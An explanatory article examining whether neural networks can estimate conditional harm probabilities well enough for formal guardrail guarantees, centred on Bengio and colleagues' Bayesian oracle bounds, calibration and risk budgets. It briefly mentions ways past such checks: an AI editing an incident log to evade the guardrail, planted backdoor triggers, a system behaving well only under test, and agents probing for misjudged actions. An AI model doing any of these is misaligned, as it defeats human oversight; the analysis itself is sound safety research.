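# Can neural networks estimate the probability of harm accurately enough for formal safety guarantees?

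## What is a conditional harm probability, and what would a guarantee built on one say?

A conditional harm probability is the probability that a specified harm occurs, given the situation an AI system is in and the action it proposes to take. Some AI safety researchers want a separate estimator to estimate this probability before the system acts, and a simple rule to block the action if the estimate is too high. The estimator would be a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters to fit data.

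Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, first proposed the idea in this form in February 2024. His paper *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggested training a network "to estimate the required conditional probabilities" and using its estimates to bound the risk of each proposed action. The bounds would converge on exact ones as computing power grew. He presented this as a research programme with most of the work still to do. Six months later, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proved some bounds of this kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) has since made a formal safety argument for a fuller design called the Scientist AI.

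Much of the proposal's appeal is that more computing power could tighten its safety bounds, whereas in most accounts of AI catastrophe more computing power makes matters worse by making AI systems more capable. Bengio argued in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the bounds could tighten because the network's estimates would move closer to a fixed mathematical target. Whether that is right depends on what the target is and how close a network can get to it.

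### Harm events and guardrails

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another holds. It is the share of cases with the second event in which the first also occurs. P(H | x, a) is the probability of H given x and a, and it equals the probability that all three hold divided by the probability that x and a both hold.

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and proposes to fill a storage tank to full pressure. The harm event H is "the tank ruptures within the hour". The context x is everything on record about the tank and the plant, and the action a is filling the tank. The probability of a rupture might be one in a million across all tanks on all days, but three in ten for a corroded tank at full pressure. Only the second number is useful for deciding whether to fill a corroded tank.

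A guardrail is a rule that blocks an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, it blocks an action estimated at 30% and allows one estimated at 1%. The rule can block every available action, which ended the episode in the simulations that Bengio and colleagues ran in 2024. The 2026 design blocks an action when taking it, rather than abstaining, raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. The log-odds are the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p, where p is the probability of harm. If the tank has a 25% chance of rupturing even when the AI system abstains, and filling it raises that chance to 30%, the log-odds rise by only 0.25. Going from 1% to 30% raises them by about 3.7.

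### Theories, prior and posterior

The estimator has to derive its 30% or 1% from data and several competing theories. A theory is a complete hypothesis about how the world produces the data, and each theory also assigns a probability to harm. The tank example needs only two theories. Either the tank is sound and has a 1% chance of rupturing when filled, or it is corroded and the chance is 30%.

The prior is the probability that each theory gets before any observations. For example, experience with other tanks of this age might support 80% for "sound" and 20% for "corroded". Engineers then run trials at low pressure and watch the gauge. If the tank is sound, the reading stays steady in 80% of trials and drops in 20%. If it is corroded, the reading stays steady in 40% and drops in 60%.

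Two trials both come out steady. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each theory given the observations, by multiplying the theory's prior by the probability of the observations under that theory, then rescaling the products to add up to one. The product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 for "sound" and 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032 for "corroded", so their posteriors are 94.1% and 5.9%.

The posterior predictive is the average harm probability across all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After two steady readings it is 0.941 × 1% + 0.059 × 30%, or about 2.7%. The table follows one tank that is in fact corroded, and the last row shows what ten further trials would produce on average.

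| Readings so far | Posterior for "corroded" | Posterior predictive | Guardrail at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6.8% | Blocks |
| 2 steady | 5.9% | 2.7% | Allows |
| 6 steady, 6 drops | 74% | 22% | Blocks |

In the middle row, the guardrail allows an action with a 30% chance of a rupture, even though the arithmetic is correct. A corroded tank gives two steady readings in a row 16% of the time, and that happened here.

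Averaging also has a weakness, which Bengio and colleagues illustrated in 2024 with a committee of wise people. Each member's theory fits the data equally well, but only one member is right, and nobody knows which. A majority vote protects everyone only if the majority happens to agree with that member. The cautious alternative is to act on the most alarming theory that is still plausible, and the 2024 bounds build on this idea. Under that rule, the verdict in the middle row of the table would depend on whether 5.9% counts as plausible.

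A realistic estimator would have to consider far more than two theories. Bengio's February post treated the theories as computer programs of any length, so that the set includes the right explanation, with a prior that favours short programs. No computer can go through such a set one theory at a time, so the network is meant to output the result of the sum directly.

### Three probabilities and the gaps between them

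There are now three different numbers that someone might mean by "the probability of harm".

The true probability, P*, is the harm probability under the theory that actually generates events. For the corroded tank it is 30%. Even from P*, we could not predict with certainty whether a particular corroded tank will fail, since seven in ten survive the filling.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior, P_n, from a fixed prior and n observations. The harm probability under P_n is the posterior predictive in the table, which is 2.7% when n is two and 22% when n is twelve. The prior and the data determine P_n, just as the millionth digit of pi is fixed whether or not anyone has computed it. The network is trained to approximate P_n.

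The estimator, Q, is the trained network, and its output is an approximation. Suppose that after all twelve trials the network outputs 3%. The action goes ahead, even though the data were good enough to justify blocking it.

P_n gets close to P* only if the prior and the data are both suitable. If the prior gives the true theory zero probability, the posterior will too, whatever the data, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. If this tank has a weld that fails only at high pressure, and neither theory allows for that, the posterior will settle on whichever wrong theory fits the low-pressure readings better. The 2024 and 2026 papers both assume realizability, which means that the true theory is among those considered and has nonzero prior probability. The data also have to bear on the question. Bengio pointed out in February 2024 that even with unlimited passive observation,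 several causal theories can fit the data and still predict different results when someone intervenes.

The gap between P_n and Q is the approximation error, and it is the one that compute closes, through a larger network, longer training, or more sampling before each answer. In his August 2024 post, Bengio stressed that convergence to the posterior requires unlimited computing but not unlimited data. This is correct, but it covers only convergence to the posterior. A perfect network in the middle row of the table would still output exactly 2.7% and let someone fill a corroded tank. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the 2026 paper. They state their safety theorem relative to P_n and exclude harms that come from honest mistakes due to lack of data or compute.

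A further difficulty, outside this chain, is whether H as written means what people intend. "The tank ruptures" is easier to define than "a person comes to serious harm", which people disagree about in good faith. The 2026 paper has the designers choose H and leaves open whether they will choose well. It remarks that an H able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably amount to a solution of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It adds that H need not be perfect, because the training process never rewards the network for bringing H about or avoiding it, and only the guardrail and the safety analysis use H. This somewhat eases the worry about training, but the guardrail relies on H to decide what to block, so a harm that H leaves out will get past it.

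In February 2024, Bengio suggested describing harm in ordinary language and having the estimator consider every plausible interpretation, weighted by the evidence, much as it weights theories. This handles vagueness but does less to solve a problem that Bengio and colleagues raised later that year. H might mean that harm occurred under one theory, and that someone recorded harm under another. While the records are correct, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data changes their relative probability from the prior. If the records ever go wrong, the new data favour the second theory, which is the wrong one, because the data are the records. An AI system able to edit the plant's incident log would therefore have a way past the guardrail, and neither more observations nor more compute would remove it.

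### Calibration and accuracy

People can observe outcomes but not P*, so they have to check a network's probabilities against outcomes. The usual check is calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, averaged over the cases that receive the same stated probability. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) opens its definition with the familiar weather example, in which it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster announces a 60% chance.

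A perfectly calibrated network can still be useless as the input to a guardrail. If 200 of 10,000 proposed actions would cause harm, a network that outputs 2% for every action is perfectly calibrated, because harm occurs in 2% of the cases that received 2%. But since every action gets the same output, any threshold either allows all of them or blocks all of them. A threshold of 5% lets through all 200 harmful actions, while a threshold of 1% also blocks the 9,800 harmless ones. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) make the same point with a predictor that ignores its input and always reports the overall frequency.

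A guardrail needs to be accurate in each individual case, meaning its output is close to the right probability for that context and action. A predictor can also have this kind of accuracy without being perfectly calibrated. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain with one who is off by a couple of percentage points on a few uncertain days and almost always right on the rest. The second fails a strict calibration test but is more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

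Scoring networks by their measured calibration error can even favour a useless network that always predicts the base rate. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, for the existing measures it examines, this constant forecast has an error at least as low as reporting the true probabilities. A truthful forecaster uses many different probabilities, each compared with only a few outcomes, so sampling noise in those outcomes counts as miscalibration. A constant forecast is compared with all the outcomes together, so the noise averages out.

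### What makes a guarantee formal

A formal guarantee is a conclusion that is proved from stated premises and holds with a stated probability. For a guardrail, the guarantee might be that if the true theory has nonzero prior probability and the posterior is computed exactly, then with probability at least 99%, the true harm probability of every action in every context stays at or below the number that the guardrail compares with its threshold. The 2024 paper contains theorems of roughly this form.

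The 99% is a probability over the histories of data that the estimator might have received, not the probability that a given action is safe. In at most one history in a hundred, the observations are misleading enough for the bound to fail somewhere. Even when the bound holds, it only limits the probability of harm, so an action that passes a 5% threshold can still cause harm one time in twenty without violating the guarantee.

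*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) counts several things as quantitative guarantees. They range from a proof that a system always meets a safety specification, relative to a model of the world, down to an estimated upper bound on risk that converges as computing resources grow. Bengio's proposal is at the weaker end, because any finite amount of compute yields only an estimate of the bound, and the proof is about what the estimates converge to.

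Testing supports a different sort of conclusion. Dalrymple and colleagues take a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is optimistic. A car that averages one failure per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one, so the test supports an upper bound of only about three failures per million miles at 95% confidence. The inference also assumes that the roads stay the same, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

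The assumption is less reliable for AI systems because some people try to make them fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day. Someone with access to training can plant a hidden trigger that testers cannot feasibly find. Bengio's August post adds that an AI system might recognise a test and behave well during it. Testing can show that a system fails in some cases, but if it finds no failures, we still don't know how closely the untested cases resemble the tested ones.

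A guardrail would avoid part of this problem by judging each action in context as it comes up, so nobody has to extrapolate from a sample of earlier cases. But it would still depend on assumptions. Realizability is a premise about the whole set of theories, and it is hard to see how anyone would check it for an ambitious world model. Assuming that next year's roads will resemble this year's is modest by comparison. The advantage of the formal version is that its premises are explicit, so critics can challenge them one at a time.

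## How does a bound on harm follow from a posterior over theories?

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024, published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025) assumes that the exact posterior over a list of theories is already known. It then derives from that posterior an upper bound on the true probability of harm, even though nobody knows which theory is true.

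An example with three theories shows why the posterior predictive is not such a number. Suppose that, after plenty of data, an AI system proposes an action, and theories A, B and C assign it these probabilities of harm.

| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.00099 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.0006 |

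The posterior predictive is the sum of the last column, about 0.0025, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would allow the action. But if C is the true theory, the action causes harm with probability 0.6. Although the posterior included C, averaging shrank its prediction a thousandfold because C had such a low posterior probability.

The average still tells us how often harm would occur over many such decisions. If C turned out to be true in one case per thousand, harm would follow about 0.25% of the time. But a guarantee about one particular world has to hold even if C is true there, so the average can't provide it.

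If the true theory is on the list, the highest harm probability that any listed theory gives is at least the true probability. But if the guardrail checks every theory, the bound will usually be useless, because a long enough list will contain a theory that predicts disaster for almost any action. If it checks only the most probable theories, it may leave out the true one. The paper's propositions cover different rules for choosing which theories to check.

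### Independent data

Bengio and colleagues start with data that are independent and identically distributed, meaning each observation is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution, as in the pressure trials on the tank. The list of theories can be infinite but must be countable, meaning the theories can be numbered one by one. No two theories may give the same probabilities to all possible observations. The true theory must also be on the list with a prior above zero, an assumption called realizability.

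Under these premises, the posterior of the true theory tends to 1 as observations accumulate. This is Proposition 3.1, which follows from a theorem J. L. Doob published in 1949. The speed depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's posterior to a rival's by a fixed amount, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the rival's predicted distribution is from the true theory's. For a corroded tank this is about 0.38 per reading, so "corroded" overtakes "sound" after about four readings on average, even though "sound" starts with four times the prior. Theories that differ only under rare conditions take far longer to separate.

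Proposition 3.3 turns this convergence into a bound on harm. For each theory, we multiply its posterior by the harm probability it gives to the proposed action, then pick the theory with the largest product. After some finite number of observations, N, the harm probability under that theory is at least as high as the true one. This holds because, after N observations, no theory has a larger posterior than the true theory. Since the chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's and its posterior is no larger, its harm probability must be at least as large.

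After two steady readings from the corroded tank, the products are 0.941 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "sound" and 0.059 × 0.30 = 0.018 for "corroded". The rule picks "corroded" and gives 30%, so the guardrail blocks an action it would have allowed using the posterior predictive of 2.7%. After a third steady reading, "sound" has the slightly larger product, and the rule gives 1% for a tank that has a 30% chance of rupturing. A corroded tank produces three steady readings in a row about 6% of the time.

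This doesn't contradict the proposition, because three readings can be fewer than N. But the proposition gives no way to calculate N, which depends on the data observed. After N observations, the theory with the largest posterior is the true one, so a guardrail could get the exact probability of harm from that theory alone. The product rule matters before the true theory has the largest posterior, when it is a sensible but unproven precaution.

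### Data that depend on earlier events

When an AI system acts, its observations are not independent, because what it observes next depends on what it did before. In the second half of the paper, a theory therefore assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations. The true theory's posterior no longer has to approach 1, but by Proposition 4.2, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times the theory's prior. The designers choose δ, the chance they are willing to accept that this bound fails.

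The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory, so W rises whenever the data are misleading. Each new observation multiplies W by the probability that the posterior predictive gave to that observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave to it. To average this ratio, we weight each possible observation by its true probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves a sum of posterior predictive probabilities. That sum is at most 1, so W cannot rise on average, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale.

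The tank example illustrates the cancellation. The prior for "corroded" is 20%, so W starts at 5. If the tank is corroded, the first reading is steady 40% of the time, which lowers the posterior to 11.1% and raises W to 9. The pressure drops the other 60% of the time, which raises the posterior to 42.9% and lowers W to 2.33. The average of W after the reading is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2.33 = 5, the same as before the reading.

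The rest of the argument relies on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a quantity is never negative and cannot rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose price you cannot expect to rise. If the price had a better than 1 in 20 chance of multiplying by 20, you could buy the stock, sell it at that point and make a profit on average, which contradicts the assumption. W rises twentyfold when the true theory's posterior falls to a twentieth of its prior.

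With δ at 5%, if the tank is corroded, the posterior of "corroded" has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 1%, however many readings the engineers take. It would fall below 1% if the first five readings were all steady, which happens with a corroded tank about 1% of the time.

Bengio and colleagues also show that no higher floor holds in general. In their example, the first observation has probability δ under the true theory and is certain under its rival, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If δ is 5% and the true theory has a prior of 1%, this observation lowers the true theory's posterior to about 0.05%. The posterior then stays there regardless of further data or compute, because no later observation can distinguish the theories.

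### Which theories the guardrail has to check

The lower bound on the true theory's posterior leads to a rule for choosing theories. The rule ranks theories by posterior, largest first, and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. By Proposition 4.4, if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule keeps the true theory at all times. This follows from the lower bound because the combined posterior can never exceed 1. It follows immediately (Proposition 4.5) that, with the same probability, the true harm probability is at most the highest harm probability among the theories kept.

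The bound can fail only if the true theory drops out of the set, so it holds for all actions and all moments together. An agent therefore cannot weaken the guarantee by proposing thousands of actions in search of one that passes. This would change if a network only approximated the posterior, since the agent could then look for actions on which the network is wrong.

In the three-theory example, the verdict depends on α.

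| Rule | Number it compares with 5% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | 0.0025 | Allows |
| Proposition 3.3 (picks B) | 0.01 | Allows |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.01 | 0.01 | Allows |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.0004 | 0.6 | Blocks |

With α at 0.01, C drops out because its posterior of 0.001 is less than 1% of the total. With α at 0.0004, C stays in, and its harm probability of 0.6 becomes the bound. At a δ of 5%, an α of 0.01 is justified only if the true theory's prior was above 20%, while an α of 0.0004 needs a prior above 0.8%. If C is true and started with a prior of 1%, the proof doesn't cover the larger α, and the guardrail reports 1% for an action with a 60% chance of harm. Designers who don't know which theory is true don't know its prior either, so they have to assume a lower limit on it.

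Proposition 4.3 of the paper gives a weaker bound that skips the selection of theories. It divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δ times the true theory's prior. With a prior of 1% in the example, this gives 0.00099 / 0.0005, or about 2. A bound of 2 is useless because no probability exceeds 1, so Bengio and colleagues recommend the selective version.

Even a well-chosen α can make the guardrail slow to allow a safe action, as the tank example shows. With a prior of 20% for "corroded" and a δ of 5%, α has to be below 0.01, say 0.009. The guardrail then keeps "corroded" in the set, and its bound on harm stays at 30%, until that theory's posterior falls below 0.9%. If the tank is sound, this takes roughly ten readings on average. A guardrail using the posterior predictive would usually let the engineers fill a sound tank after one reading.

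### When the true theory has a tiny prior

The tank example had only two theories, both with sizable priors. To meet its aims, the proposal needs a much longer list, such as the computer programs in Bengio's February 2024 post. A common prior for such a list halves with every extra bit of program length. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down (about a dozen characters of text), its prior is 2^-100, or roughly 8 × 10^-31. At a δ of 5%, α then has to be below about 4 × 10^-32. Even with a δ of 50%, that limit would be only ten times higher.

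With α this small, the guardrail has to check nearly every theory that the data have not flatly contradicted. The definition of this set of theories limits its size. If the leading theory has a posterior of 90% and α is 0.01, the set holds at most 11 theories. If the leading theory has a posterior of 50% and α is 4 × 10^-32, it can hold up to about 2 × 10^31. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. Even with unlimited computation, the bound would often be close to 1.

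Suppose we add to the true theory a clause saying that some particular action, which nobody has ever taken, destroys the plant. The modified theory makes the same predictions as the true one about everything so far, so its posterior is the true theory's posterior halved once for each bit in the clause. When the true theory has reached a posterior of 50%, the set still contains every such theory with a clause of up to about 100 bits. For almost any new action, one of these theories predicts disaster, so the guardrail blocks the action.

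Bengio listed this first among the open questions in his August 2024 post, asking whether a bound can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it. A better prior would help a lot. If engineers can name a few dozen theories of how a tank fails and are confident that one of them is right, the true theory's prior might be 1%, and an α just under 0.0005 would be small enough. The bound is therefore most useful for narrow systems that people already understand. A useful bound is much harder to get for an AI system acting in the open world.

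The 2026 design from Bengio and colleagues, whose threshold also allows for estimation error, reduces this problem slightly by comparing each action with abstaining. A theory in which the plant explodes whatever the AI system does therefore no longer blocks any action, though one in which the proposed action causes the explosion still can.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a bandit, a standard toy problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms and sees only that arm's reward. Their bandit had 10 arms, each with a known list of ten features that were either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted toward the reward, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features it had. Each reward also included random noise with a variance of 1.

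Each possible hidden list was a theory, so there were up to 1,024 theories. The agent began with equal priors on all the lists and updated by Bayes' rule after each reward. It favoured arms with high expected reward but sometimes picked others. Because its choices depended on earlier rewards, the data were not independent.

Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, but ended sooner if a reward exceeded the highest average reward of any arm, which made the bandit explode. The most rewarding arm was therefore the most dangerous, with a true harm probability of exactly 0.5. For every setting, Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, including one that "cheated" by using the true theory.

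| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory (cheating) | None at low thresholds, fairly common at 0.1 | The standard of comparison |
| Posterior predictive | None at low thresholds, slightly more than cheating at higher ones | Somewhat below cheating at higher thresholds |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent and early | Low, because episodes end early |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | Close to posterior predictive | Close to posterior predictive |
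| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Few, even at higher thresholds | Low, because it blocks almost everything |
| Proposition 3.3 | Few, much like α near 0 | Low |

Even the cheating guardrail let many agents die at a threshold of 0.1, because limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk over a whole episode. An agent that took 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of harm, would die in 93% of episodes. Keeping that figure to 5% would require a threshold of about 0.2% per action.

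In the bandit experiment, plain averaging did about as well as the best setting of the cautious rule, although the paper warns about the dangers of averaging. The experiment suited averaging because the experimenters drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the true theory never started with a lower probability than the others. The cautious bound should matter more when the prior makes the true theory unlikely, but the experiment did not test that.

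The guarantee also hardly applied at the settings where the cautious rule was useful. Every theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so a δ of 5% required an α below 0.00005. For any α above about 0.001, Proposition 4.5 gives no guarantee, because even a δ of 100% would not satisfy its condition. If the middling values of α were above that, the guarantee did not cover the guardrail that performed well. At the α required for a δ of 5%, a theory whose prediction for the chosen arm is off by 1 takes about 20 pulls to drop out of the set, and an episode lasts only 25, so it is not surprising that small values of α blocked nearly everything.

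The most worrying result came from a separate run in which the agent picked arms at random, with no guardrail and no deaths, so that Bengio and colleagues could compare the bound with the true harm probability. For large α, the bound held far more often than the theory guaranteed, but it usually underestimated the harm probability of the most dangerous arm, which was 0.5. The high success rate came from the safer arms, so a test that counted how often the bound held over all actions would have missed this failure.

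Selection probably explains much of this. The most dangerous arm is the one with the highest true average reward, and most other theories will rate it lower. A large α makes this worse by leaving few theories to take the maximum over. At the start of an episode, when all theories have equal posterior probability, an α of 0.1 keeps only ten theories, and an arbitrary tie-break decides which ten.

The agent's posterior in these experiments came directly from Bayes' rule over the 1,024 lists, with no neural network estimates involved. Bengio describes the experiments as toy settings "where the Bayesian calculations can be made exactly". They test what a guardrail does with an exact posterior and are no evidence about whether a neural network could supply one.

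### Can anyone check the premises?

Every bound in the paper assumes realizability. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen without it, using a fair coin and two theories, one in which the coin favours heads and one in which it favours tails by the same margin. Each flip shifts the odds towards one wrong theory or the other. If the two theories put the chance of heads at 70% and 30%, odds of nearly 5,000 to 1 for one of them would not be unusual after 100 flips. The odds will later swing just as far the other way and never settle, so at almost any moment the posterior would put nearly all its probability on a false theory.

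*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises a sharper objection to *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* It is an unsigned draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against work written with language models. The source is weak, but the argument can be judged separately. According to the draft, confirming that the true theory is on the list requires verifying that the list models the world well enough to predict harm. A working safety guarantee was supposed to make that check unnecessary, so the guarantee and its premise depend on each other. The draft adds that the bound has no approximate version that holds when the premise fails.

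The second point is a little too strong. The posterior can still settle on the closest theory, as it would for the tank with the faulty weld, provided that the data are independent and one theory is closer to the truth than the rest. It fails to settle in the coin example only because the two wrong theories are equally close. But the closest theory is the one that best predicts the observations, and it can be far from the best at predicting harm.

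The charge of circularity needs qualifying, because knowing that the true theory is somewhere on a list requires much less than knowing which actions are safe. Designers can make it likely that the list contains the truth, without any check, by making the list enormous. Bengio's statement of the results assumes a "sufficiently broad prior", and if the world follows rules that a computer could simulate, a list of all programs contains the right one. But a longer list leaves less prior probability for the truth, which forces α down until the guardrail blocks nearly everything. A short list gives a useful bound but brings back the question of whether the truth is on it. The circularity objection is therefore strongest against the versions of the guardrail that people would want to use.

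The set of theories must also be countable, however broad it is. If the theories include a continuous quantity, such as a corrosion rate, the prior usually spreads smoothly over its range and gives each exact value a probability of zero, so the bounds don't apply directly. For families of theories with a fixed number of such quantities, classical results show that the posterior narrows around the true values at a known rate, given some smoothness conditions. Bengio and colleagues cite these results but do not derive a harm bound from them.

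The argument so far assumes access to the exact posterior, which many readers would call the hard part. A co-author who reposted Bengio's August 2024 post for an AI safety audience anticipated this objection. He asked whether building such an oracle would first require other advances, such as a way to get an AI system to reveal what it knows about harm. He answered "yes, I think so" and guessed that Bengio would agree. He described the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. Such a safety case is a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough, with theorems supporting some of its steps.

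## How accurate does the estimate have to be?

A working guardrail would have only a neural network's approximation of the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to correct conservatively for the errors of an imperfect predictor. The size of error the guardrail can tolerate depends on how much total harm people would accept and how many actions that total covers.

### Dividing a total risk among actions

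A guardrail applies its threshold to one action at a time, but most people care whether a serious accident happens at all during, say, a year of operation. The risk over many actions can be much higher than the risk of each one. In the bandit, for example, a 10% risk on each of 25 actions would give a 93% chance of at least one harm. The formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the risk per action and n is the number of actions.

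That formula assumes equal and independent risks, but the union bound requires neither. Under the union bound, the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. For 25 actions at 10% the sum is 2.5, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. When the risks are small, the bound is close to the formula's result. At 0.2% per action, the bound is 5% and the formula gives 4.9%. The bound also holds when later actions depend on earlier ones, as long as each action's risk stays below the threshold whatever has happened so far.

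Suppose an AI system takes a million actions a day, and its operators accept a 1% chance of a serious accident per year. Dividing 0.01 by 365 million actions gives a limit of about 2.7 × 10^-11 per action. If the operators accepted a 1% chance per day, the limit would still be only 10^-8 per action.

Equal shares are the simplest way to divide the total risk, but other divisions are possible. If only a thousand of the million daily actions could cause an accident, each of those could be allowed a 2.7 × 10^-8 probability of causing one. Bengio and colleagues (2026) mention both a fixed threshold for each output and a running budget that the system draws down, and leave the details to future work. They limit how much the whole deployment may raise the log-odds of harm compared with always abstaining. They also warn that many individually acceptable outputs could combine into a larger effect,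 so even with an exact posterior, someone has to check or assume that the total stays within its limit.

A log-odds budget can require very accurate estimates. If the budget allows the odds of harm to double, the log-odds can rise by 0.69 in total. If the increases from separate outputs add up, and a million outputs share the budget equally, each gets about 7 × 10^-7. To enforce that limit, the network would have to distinguish harm probabilities that differ by less than one part in a million.

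Neither guardrail paper proposes a figure for acceptable risk, and the 2026 paper treats it as a value judgement for the designers. Other industries have long had such figures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, collected several from their time:

| System | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Civil airliners | Fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour, excluding software faults |
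| A key computer system for US air traffic control | Unavailable less than 10^-7 of the time, or 3 seconds a year |
| A safety-critical processor for urban trains | Failure probability below 10^-12 per hour |

They defended the airliner figure by calculating the risk across a fleet. At 10^-9 per hour, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure, assuming each aircraft flies roughly nine hours a day. Since an airliner has many critical systems, they did not think the requirement unreasonable. For an AI system that takes a million actions a day, 10^-9 per hour would mean 2.4 × 10^-14 per action.

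Such strict numbers don't suit every use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could still reduce risk to patients. The 2026 guardrail also assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that a setting where doing nothing is risky needs a separate analysis.

The accuracy required of the guardrail also depends on how often it has to step in. Engineers usually rate a safety system, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, by its probability of failing when it is needed. If an agent proposes one disastrous action a year, a guardrail that misses 1 in 100 of them meets the 1% target. If it proposes ten a day, the guardrail can miss only about 3 in a million. The requirement is therefore much looser for an agent that is already mostly safe. This assumes that the guardrail's misses are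 unrelated to what the agent proposes, which would be false for an agent that seeks out actions the guardrail misjudges.

### Absolute error and ratio error

A guardrail can allow for a network's errors with an additive safety margin. If the estimate Q is always within δ of the posterior probability P_n, the guardrail can subtract δ from its threshold, and any action that passes will have a P_n below the original threshold. The 2026 paper proposes this kind of margin for threshold decisions.

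Subtracting the error δ from the threshold works well for common harms. With a δ of 0.01 and a threshold of 5%, the guardrail passes estimates up to 4%. But with the same δ and a threshold of 10^-4, the guardrail blocks everything, because an action would need a negative estimate, below −0.0099, to pass. Even an action with a P_n of half that threshold passes reliably only if δ is at most 2.5 × 10^-5, because the network might overestimate the risk by δ and the guardrail subtracts another δ from the threshold.

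An additive error also treats very different mistakes as equal. In each row below, the network understates the probability of harm by about 0.001.

| P_n | Estimate Q | Difference in log-odds | Guardrail at 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.004 | Blocks, correctly |
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.02 | Blocks, correctly |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 6.9 | Allows, wrongly |

In the last row, a million such actions would cause about a thousand accidents, but the network's estimates imply only one. This error matters because the threshold lies between those two accident rates. Thresholds for severe harms are small, so the important measure of error is the ratio between the estimate and the target. When both probabilities are small, the difference in their log-odds is almost exactly the logarithm of that ratio.

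If the network never underestimates the probability of harm by more than a factor of ten, the guardrail can compare each estimate with a tenth of the threshold. At a threshold of 10^-4, it would pass estimates up to 10^-5. The same margin would work for a threshold of 10^-11. Overestimates can block useful actions, but they don't let dangerous ones through. Relative error hardly matters for large risks, because an estimate of 0.3 for a P_n of 0.6 leads to the same decision.

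### What clipping does

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues assumes that the network converges to P_n in absolute difference, meaning that both δ and the share of queries with an error above δ shrink to zero as training continues. But its guardrail compares log-odds, and when a probability is close to zero, a tiny absolute error can be a very large error in log-odds. The assumption therefore doesn't by itself make the guardrail reliable.

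The paper clips probabilities before taking log-odds, replacing any value below a small number ε with ε and any value above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. This avoids infinite log-odds. For any fixed ε, it also ensures that convergence in absolute difference implies convergence in clipped log-odds, because between ε and 1 − ε the log-odds change by at most 1/(ε(1 − ε)) per unit of probability. With ε at 10^-6, an absolute error of 10^-7 therefore shifts the clipped log-odds by at most about 0.1.

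The drawback is that the guardrail can't distinguish between risks below ε. With ε at 0.001, it registers no increase when an action raises the probability of harm from 10^-6 to 10^-3. So ε itself acts as a risk threshold, although the paper introduces it as a technical convenience and gives no value for it. With a million actions a day, an ε of 10^-6 could hide an average of one accident a day. The target of 1% a year would require an ε of around 10^-11, and the absolute error would then have to be about 10^-12 to keep the log-odds accurate to within 0.1. The paper leaves to future work how quickly errors shrink with compute, so it doesn't show how much compute that precision would take.

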